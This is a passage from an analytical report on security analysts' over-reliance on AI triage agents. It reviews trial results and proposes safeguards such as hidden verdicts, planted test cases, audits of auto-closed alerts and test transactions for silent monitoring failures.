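The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent's perfect record on those 93 emails. Bono writes that Microsoft's measurements on large samples are close to the 80% precision and recall he simulated. At that accuracy the gain is about 5 times, and it falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are attacks. These gains are still large, but the inconsistent times also make them hard to recompute.

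### Should anyone read the emails an agent clears?

Since analysts mostly agree with benign verdicts, Bono argues that there is little benefit in showing them those emails. But analysts in the aware group still caught 54% of the attacks behind false benign verdicts, and the control group caught 83% of the same kind of email. His results allow a rough comparison of the alternatives when the agent's recall is 80%:

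only malicious verdicts reviewed: 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70

everything reviewed, all verdicts shown: 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.81

everything reviewed, benign verdicts hidden: 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.87

The table applies the trial's error rates to 1,000 emails, of which 200 are attacks, with the agent's precision also at 80%. The results are calculated, and nobody has tested the last procedure.

| Procedure | Emails read | Attacks caught | False alarms |
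|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| Analysts read only malicious verdicts | 200 | 141 | 22 |
| Analysts read everything, all verdicts shown | 1,000 | 162 | 128 |
| Analysts read everything, benign verdicts hidden | 1,000 | 174 | 288 |
| Analysts read everything, no agent | 1,000 | 164 | 285 |

Reading only the malicious verdicts catches fewer attacks than working without the agent. Bono's summary gives a recall of 0.70, against 0.79 for the control group, although the error rates imply 0.82 for the control group. After adjusting for experience, he found a gap of 4 percentage points that was not statistically significant, and he concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. But he had asked whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that it did.

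Whether analysts who read only the flagged emails catch as many attacks as unaided analysts depends mainly on the agent's recall, the share of all attacks it flags. If analysts confirm 88% of the attacks it flags, the agent must flag about 93% of all attacks for them to match unaided analysts. The agent flagged every attack in the original 93 emails, so reading the unflagged ones would have revealed no more.

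Reading the 800 extra cleared emails takes about 27 hours, assuming two minutes per email. With the benign verdicts hidden, analysts find 33 more attacks, which works out to 48 minutes and eight false alarms per attack. With the verdicts shown, they find only 22 more, at 74 minutes and five false alarms per attack. By comparison, reading the malicious verdicts takes less than three minutes per attack caught.

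An hour of work is worth spending to find an attack that would have given someone an employee's password. But a team that leaves most of its other alerts unread might catch more attacks by spending those 27 hours on them instead. If the agent's recall were 95%, each extra attack would take about three hours to find, and the case for reading everything would be much weaker.

The 0.87 figure is probably optimistic. If analysts see a verdict on some emails and a blank on the others, they will soon work out what the blank means. The agent's real mistakes are also likely to fall on difficult emails, where people make more mistakes too, whereas Bono planted his errors on emails that the agent had judged correctly. Only 5% of the cleared emails are attacks, and the prevalence effect may lower the share that analysts catch. These problems are a stronger argument against reviewing every cleared email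 than for reviewing none. Reviewing a small sample would take much less work, and the next section covers such safeguards.

The table also shows an unexpected harm from relying too little on the agent. When analysts review its malicious verdicts, they remove 18 false alarms but also dismiss 19 real attacks. If the response is only to delete an email, an organisation might do better to let the agent act on those verdicts without review and have analysts check the doubtful cases.

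### Language models and independent judgement

Other experiments provide less evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave six tasks based on an entry-level certification exam to 21 master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model.

The students with a model did better on most routine questions. For example, 88% of them recognised a legitimate email, compared with 18% of the unaided students. They did less well on a hard question whose correct answer was to share threat intelligence, where several chose other defences. The researchers interpret their results partly as automation bias, but they planted no wrong advice, so the students may have followed a mistaken model or may have found the question difficult.

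A few students also relied on the model too little. They answered demanding questions without consulting it, although they were free to use it, and their answers tended to be vaguer and less effective.

The models seem to have made the students' answers more alike. When students matched four defences to four threats, all those with a model gave the same answer for two of the defences. No more than 55% of the unaided students gave the same answer for any defence. A team that shares one model may therefore get less from a second opinion than it thinks, because two analysts can agree for the same wrong reason.

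Pekaric and colleagues suggest that psychologically resilient people use language models better, based on a strong correlation between scores on a resilience questionnaire and accuracy in the group with models. The ten students' questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation is fragile and depends on differences of a point or two.

### What analysts say about their own trust

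Analysts' stated preferences make shared control difficult. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts wanted tasks to be entirely human or fully automated, with little in between. Having a person approve an automated recommendation is a form of shared control. Nearly half of the organisations in Strike48's survey either used this arrangement or had people carry out the actions themselves.

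Analysts' preferences about automation don't measure how often they wrongly trust it. An analyst might want a dull task fully automated without believing that the tool is always right, and might want to do another task by hand because it is interesting. Still, people who dislike approving a machine's recommendations may not do it very carefully.

Practitioners worry about over-reliance. The interviewers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* presented it to participants as one of several risks and defined it as dependence that reduces necessary human oversight, so the participants' concern partly reflects what the interviewers asked about.

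Analysts in the field have seemed more cautious than these worries suggest. Analysts at the university SOC overruled a third of their agent's verdicts, and eSentire analysts seldom asked GPT-4 whether something was malicious. Neither observation shows how trust develops over several years. SecurityBrief UK reports that the eSentire researchers plan to follow analysts for another two years and track changes in how they use language models.

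Swimlane, which sells security automation software, surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders in the UK and the US, all at organisations that already use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Microsoft's trial, only 54% of the analysts who saw a false benign verdict on an attack recognised the error. The groups and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason to doubt self-assessments.

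In the survey, 48% of respondents also said they would rely on their own judgement if the AI's recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. The other 52% may have chosen a different answer about when they would intervene, so they would not necessarily follow the AI against the evidence.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by repeatedly triaging the same harmless alerts. If an AI tool takes over that work, they may never learn enough to notice when the tool is wrong. Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026) reports a similar warning from several instructors at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In their view, the weak point is an analyst who accepts a confident, well-presented answer without the skill to question it.

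Swimlane's survey has the most recent figures on this, but they describe impressions. In TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, 62% of respondents said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them. Job satisfaction had improved for 92% of the first group and 91% of the second. Managers therefore can't tell from job satisfaction whether analysts are still learning, as Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* (2026) points out. Analysts may be happy because their work has become more interesting or easier.

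Nobody tested the respondents' skills before or after their employers introduced AI, so the survey can't show that anyone's skills declined. People may not notice a gradual decline, and those who blame AI for one may have had too little training for other reasons. The survey also left out organisations that don't use AI, so it has no comparison group. The leaders and practitioners surveyed came from different organisations, so the leaders' more optimistic answers don't prove that they misjudge their own teams.

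Infosecurity Magazine reports that 37% of respondents expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and another 10% expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Lyne of the SANS Institute warns that if too few people learn the basic skills now, there will be no senior experts later. Employers report more mixed responses. In Strike48's survey, 42% were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise AI agents, 38% were moving them into investigation and 30% were hiring more entry-level analysts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Retraining analysts as supervisors could worsen the skills problem if they have not investigated enough alerts to recognise when an agent's verdict is wrong.

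A loss of skill would change which decisions are worth giving to people. In the file-server example, review by an analyst who caught 90% of attacks was cheaper than automatic isolation up to a 15.8% probability of attack. If the analyst caught only 80%, that limit would fall to 8.6%. An organisation that recalculated its thresholds would then let the tool isolate more servers by itself, leaving its analysts with even less practice.

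## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Some experiments support making people think about a case before they see the AI's answer, but none of them were done in security, and the results conflict. Researchers have tested ways of explaining an AI's recommendations, and a tool that structures investigations, on small groups of security analysts. The case for audits and checks for silence rests mostly on arithmetic. These safeguards can find mistakes that an inattentive reviewer has let through, but they don't make anyone more attentive.

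The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Findings from hospitals may therefore not hold in a SOC.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One safeguard is to hide the AI tool's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. The analyst then has to look at the evidence first, and any disagreement with the tool is on record.

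*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test in which 199 paid online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to ask for it.

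When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three other designs. Those designs raised accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% achieved by people working without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the improvement can't be attributed to answering first in particular. Accuracy over all the questions was almost the same (56% and 57%), which implies that the designs lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right.

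Experts showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% against 91%) and took no longer. After seeing the AI's assessment, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's.

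For findings that radiologists usually agree about, making their own diagnosis first raised their accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The experiment was too small to measure such differences reliably. If they are real, the AI would have to be wrong more than a third of the time for diagnosing first to improve overall accuracy. A SOC whose AI is wrong less often might still accept lower overall accuracy if the mistakes prevented were missed attacks.

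Other experts have been easier to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' AI-assisted percentage estimates fell, on average, about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's. Time pressure made the effect stronger. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three designs meant to make people think first did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

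Singh and colleagues, who built the ContextBuddy assistant, warn that delaying recommendations may lead experienced analysts who already distrust AI to ignore correct ones. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A SOC that delays recommendations should probably send disagreements between the analyst and the AI to a second analyst automatically.

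### Source evidence beside each claim

An analyst can check a claim more easily if the supporting log entry appears next to it. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A paragraph describing a login as suspicious doesn't meet that condition if the analyst still has to search for the login.

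The evidence from security is indirect. At the university SOC, analysts used the agent more after it began attaching screenshots of its sources, but nobody measured whether they caught more of its errors.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims to check, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two source documents without leaving the page, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so. The easiest improvement for a SOC may therefore be to put the records on the same screen as the AI's verdict.

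In one experiment, a written explanation made people less likely to read the evidence. In the group without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, and the explanations didn't significantly change that rate. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

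### Confidence figures and trust signals

A confidence figure is supposed to help analysts decide which outputs need more checking. It can do this only if it is calibrated, and people may follow it even when it isn't. Warren and colleagues deliberately made the AI's certainty unrelated to whether it was right, but participants still accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

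Other results from outside security are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence led them to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while asking them to reflect on their own confidence did little. In the experiment with pictures of meals, a version that displayed the AI's confidence when it was low did not differ significantly from the version with an explanation alone.

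For security, Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display:

| Display | Accuracy | Average time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
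| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

For example, the third display stated that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a threat list. The results suggest that a confidence figure alone is the weakest of the four displays. They don't show that any display reduces over-reliance, because every group saw explanations and Rajhans did not report how often people followed wrong recommendations. Rajhans works for a security vendor. Decisions that take 20 seconds are also much simpler than most investigations.

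Chowdhury and Tanvir's paper on trust signals compares three "interfaces" for alert triage, but each is only a threshold rule applied to a benchmark dataset. The baseline uses the usual threshold of 0.5. The "misaligned" interface, which represents an analyst who trusts raw confidence figures too much, uses 0.7, and the "aligned" one uses the calibrated threshold of 0.091. The aligned interface misses fewer attacks because its threshold is much lower. The study did not test people, so its results can't show how an analyst would respond to a real interface.

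A planned study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would mainly compare the baseline with the aligned interface, which adds a confidence figure, an uncertainty label and a recommendation all at once. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show which of the three had helped.

A reviewer might see a calibrated probability of 12% as a reason to close an alert, even though it is above a 9.1% threshold. Displaying both numbers, along with what the tool would do at that threshold, might prevent this misunderstanding.

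### Structured investigations

A checklist reduces over-reliance only indirectly, by making analysts gather evidence before they reach a verdict. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed how junior analysts at a commercial SOC work with and without a checklist (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, NDSS workshop, 2025).

In the first experiment, five analysts talked through 400 investigations of 200 alerts. They nearly always looked at the affected machine's activity, but they checked what the detection rule meant or looked at related alerts in only about half of the investigations. They often relied on memory, and only one analyst ever looked up how often an alert had fired before.

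The researchers then added a panel to the SOC's alert screen with four tabs: whether the alert is relevant, which other alerts relate to it, what the machine was doing, and what evidence there is of an attack. The panel fills in some answers and runs some searches with one click. About a year later, four new analysts used it in 36 investigations, which covered 18 of the same alerts.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
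|---|---|---|
| Checked relevance | 53% | 100% |
| Checked related alerts | 48% | 89% |
| Checked the machine's activity | 97% | 94% |
| Checked evidence of an attack | 58% | 86% |
| Median actions, attack alerts | 8 | 5.5 |
| Median actions, harmless alerts | 4 | 4 |

Some of the increase comes from the mix of alerts, because attacks made up more than half of the second set and a ninth of the first. But analysts also checked related alerts more often when only attacks are counted (100%, up from 50%). On harmless alerts, some kept looking for evidence after they had enough to close the alert, so the panel may waste time on simple cases.

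The two groups were small, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random or report whether verdicts became more accurate. No AI gave advice. Kersten and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which following the same steps raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who is right 70% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. Whether the steps also protect against a wrong AI verdict is untested.

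### Planted test cases

At airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. A SOC can similarly plant simulated attacks among real alerts. The team can then check the analyst's answers against known ones. Planted cases also make attacks less rare, which might counteract the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Researchers have used planted cases to measure over-reliance on AI advice, but have not tested whether they also reduce it.

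*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an example of over-reliance from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

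In security, the Microsoft trial used planted errors in the same way. Kersten and colleagues planted attacks in a working security operations center (SOC) by replaying recorded attack traffic past its sensors, with altered times and target addresses. The replay left matching records in the network logs, as a real attack would, for analysts to find when they checked the alert. To test reliance on an AI, the SOC would also have to attach a false AI verdict to the alert.

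Planted test cases take up analysts' time. The tool must block any real response to them, and someone on duty must know which cases are planted so they can step in if a colleague acts on one. One planted case per shift gives each analyst about 20 in four weeks. An analyst who catches 15 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91% (95% confidence interval), so managers should judge the team's combined result before any individual's.

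### Training on errors and working without AI

Training on a system's real errors would show analysts what its mistakes look like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, but general warnings may not be enough. Bono told the analysts in his trial how often the agent's benign verdicts were wrong, and many still accepted the wrong ones. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the agent's limits and told them to treat its output as decision support, but had no unbriefed group for comparison.

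Specific examples may work better. The agent's mistake about the infostealer would make a good exercise, because the analyst has to notice that a file's hash came from a reference link rather than the machine. The exercises should mix correct and incorrect verdicts. The mammogram readers saw only correct suggestions at first and then followed wrong ones, but people who see too many errors early may keep distrusting a tool after it improves.

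Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill reviewers need to disagree with it. Its effect on security analysts is also untested. If the AI saves 30% to 50% of the time on a ticket, as the university analysts believed, doing a tenth of the tickets without it adds about 4% to 10% to the total workload.

The tool should randomly select some tickets for analysts to judge without seeing the AI's verdict, but still run the AI on them so the two can be compared. Suppose analysts agree with the AI on 95% of tickets when they can see its verdict and on 80% when they can't. Seeing the verdict raised agreement by 15 points, although this doesn't show who was right. Analysts may also repeat mistakes they learned from the AI when they work without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a test for this in which people first work with a biased system and then do the same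 task alone.

### Auditing closed alerts

When a tool closes alerts automatically, an audit is often the only way to notice a missed attack before it does damage. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen closures and find no missed attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all closures are mistakes. This is because the chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, where *q* is the true share of mistakes, and that chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. At that rate, a tool that closes 10,000 alerts a week would still miss about 100 attacks a week.

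This is a weak assurance for 300 reviews, which take 50 hours at ten minutes per alert. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or ten attacks a week, takes about 3,000 clean reviews and 500 hours. The exact number is nearer 2,600 because the sample would cover a large share of the week's alerts. A team can instead review 300 alerts a week for ten weeks, which gives the same limit for the average over that period but could hide a bad week after a software update.

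The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. In the Microsoft trial, analysts caught 54% of attacks labelled harmless and 83% of the same kind of attack without a label. At those rates, 300 clean reviews support a limit no lower than 1.8% with the label and 1.2% without it. Auditors should therefore not see the tool's verdict, and the audited alerts should be mixed with new ones so that auditors can't guess the verdict.

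Reviewing the riskiest closed alerts finds more missed attacks than reviewing a random sample of the same size. As an invented example, suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts and misses 20 attacks among them. Suppose 500 of those alerts involve important servers, unfamiliar types of alert or verdicts close to the threshold, and these 500 include 15 of the missed attacks. Reviewers who check them could find up to 15 attacks, whereas a random sample of 500 would contain one on average.

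| 300 reviews | Missed attacks found, on average | Limit for the other 9,500, if no attack turns up there |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.6 | About 100 |
| 200 high-risk, 100 from the rest | 6 | About 280 |
| All high-risk | 9 | None |

If the tool had missed 20 attacks, a random sample would find none of them more than half the time. Reviewing only high-risk closures would find nine, but that result can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because nine in 300 is 3%, which would wrongly suggest 300 missed attacks among all 10,000 closures. The sample would also provide no information about the other 9,500 closures, where an unexpected kind of mistake would be. Splitting the reviews between random and high-risk closures keeps some of the benefits of each method, as long as the team calculates a separate rate for each group.

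An audit also doesn't measure recall. If only 20 attacks reached the tool that week, it could have closed all of them without exceeding a limit of 100 missed attacks. Replaying known attacks tests recall more directly. If the tool closes none of 60 replayed attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the tool would close fewer than about 5% of similar attacks.

### When no alert fires

Audits and planted verdicts test what happens to existing alerts. If a sensor fails or an attacker turns off a machine's logging, there may be no alert to review. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a preprint that proposes a framework without testing it, warns that analysts may then assume "no news is good news". It recommends integrity checks and warnings about missing data.

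A warning about missing data works only for sources that are normally busy. If a sensor raises an average of 60 alerts an hour at random times, about one in 22,000 ten-minute periods would pass without an alert by chance. If it averages two alerts a day, a full day without one would occur by chance about once a week.

Test transactions check a monitoring system by creating a regular event with a known result. A network operations center can place a test call every ten minutes. A security operations center can put a harmless test file, which antivirus products are designed to detect, on one machine every hour and check that the alert reaches an analyst's queue. If the detection appears in the antivirus log but not in the queue, the fault lies somewhere between them.

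Test calls take longer to detect partial failures. If three quarters of calls fail, as in the Optus outage, three test calls have a 98% chance of including a failure. If a fifth of calls fail, the network operations centre (NOC) needs 14 tests for a 95% chance, which takes about two hours and twenty minutes at one test every ten minutes. Each test covers only the route it uses, so the NOC needs separate tests for each region and type of call.

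Customer reports can reveal failures that the tests don't cover, if they reach someone who can investigate. At Optus, the call centre escalated none of them. A simple rule might be to send any report of a failed emergency call straight to the NOC, even if every monitor looks normal.

A second sensor helps if it doesn't share the first sensor's weaknesses. Firewall records, for example, can show which machines are active. If 1,000 machines send traffic and only 970 send security logs, the SOC has 30 machines to check. A second program reading the same security logs would miss those 30 too.

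### One shift from start to finish

The following workflow combines these safeguards for a SOC with four analysts on an eight-hour shift. The tool closes 10,000 alerts a week, or about 480 a shift, and leaves 100 for people. All the numbers are assumptions, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Who | What they check | What the tool records |
|---|---|---|
| Shift lead, at the start | Whether every important log source is reporting and the latest test events arrived | Missing sources and failed tests |
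| NOC engineer, throughout | Test calls, customer reports and faults during maintenance | Time from first sign to investigation |
| First analyst | The evidence for each alert, before seeing the AI's verdict on important machines or proposed actions | First verdict, records opened, final verdict and time taken |
| Second analyst | Any alert on which the first analyst and the AI disagree, without seeing either verdict | Independent verdict |
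| Any analyst | 15 closed alerts mixed into the queue, ten of them high-risk | Missed attacks in each group |
| Operator | Four planted errors, one per analyst, and the random choice of ten alerts with no AI verdict | Errors caught, and agreement with the hidden verdicts |

Three of the planted errors are attacks labelled harmless, and one is a harmless event labelled malicious. The shift lead holds the list of these errors. The tool reveals each error after the analyst files a final verdict, so the errors also serve as training.

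Alerts during maintenance need their own rule. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* suggests marking alerts that coincide with a software change as "change window likely", possibly with a lower severity. That label can help an analyst understand a burst of alerts, but the same assumption misled the engineers at Optus. In this workflow, the NOC engineer may accept planned work as the cause only after a test transaction shows that the service still works.

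If an audited alert takes ten minutes and any other takes 12, the audits take two and a half hours and the planted errors about 50 minutes. Reviewing ten alerts without AI adds one to two hours. The total is between four and five and a half hours, or roughly 13% to 17% of the analysts' 32 hours. A smaller team could begin with the test events and the audit, which don't require analysts to change how they work.

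### Recognising uncritical approval

The override rate, the share of AI verdicts that analysts reject, is easy to measure but proves nothing alone. A low rate is what a manager would see if the AI were nearly always right, and also if nobody were checking it. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 verdicts and reject only wrong ones:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 100 |
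| Wrong verdicts rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 0 | 80 |

Planting errors that are about as hard to spot as real ones would distinguish the two, because team A should catch nearly all of them and team B about a fifth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The team should therefore also measure how often analysts accept verdicts known to be correct, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

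The SOC can also check how long analysts take per decision. If opening the necessary records takes at least 90 seconds, an analyst who approves a verdict after 20 seconds can't have looked at them. The SOC should compare times only between alerts of the same type, since an experienced analyst may need very little time for a familiar one. If times fall while the catch rate holds steady, analysts are probably becoming more skilled. If both fall, analysts are probably approving verdicts without checking them, and the SOC should stop counting their approvals as evidence that the tool is accurate.
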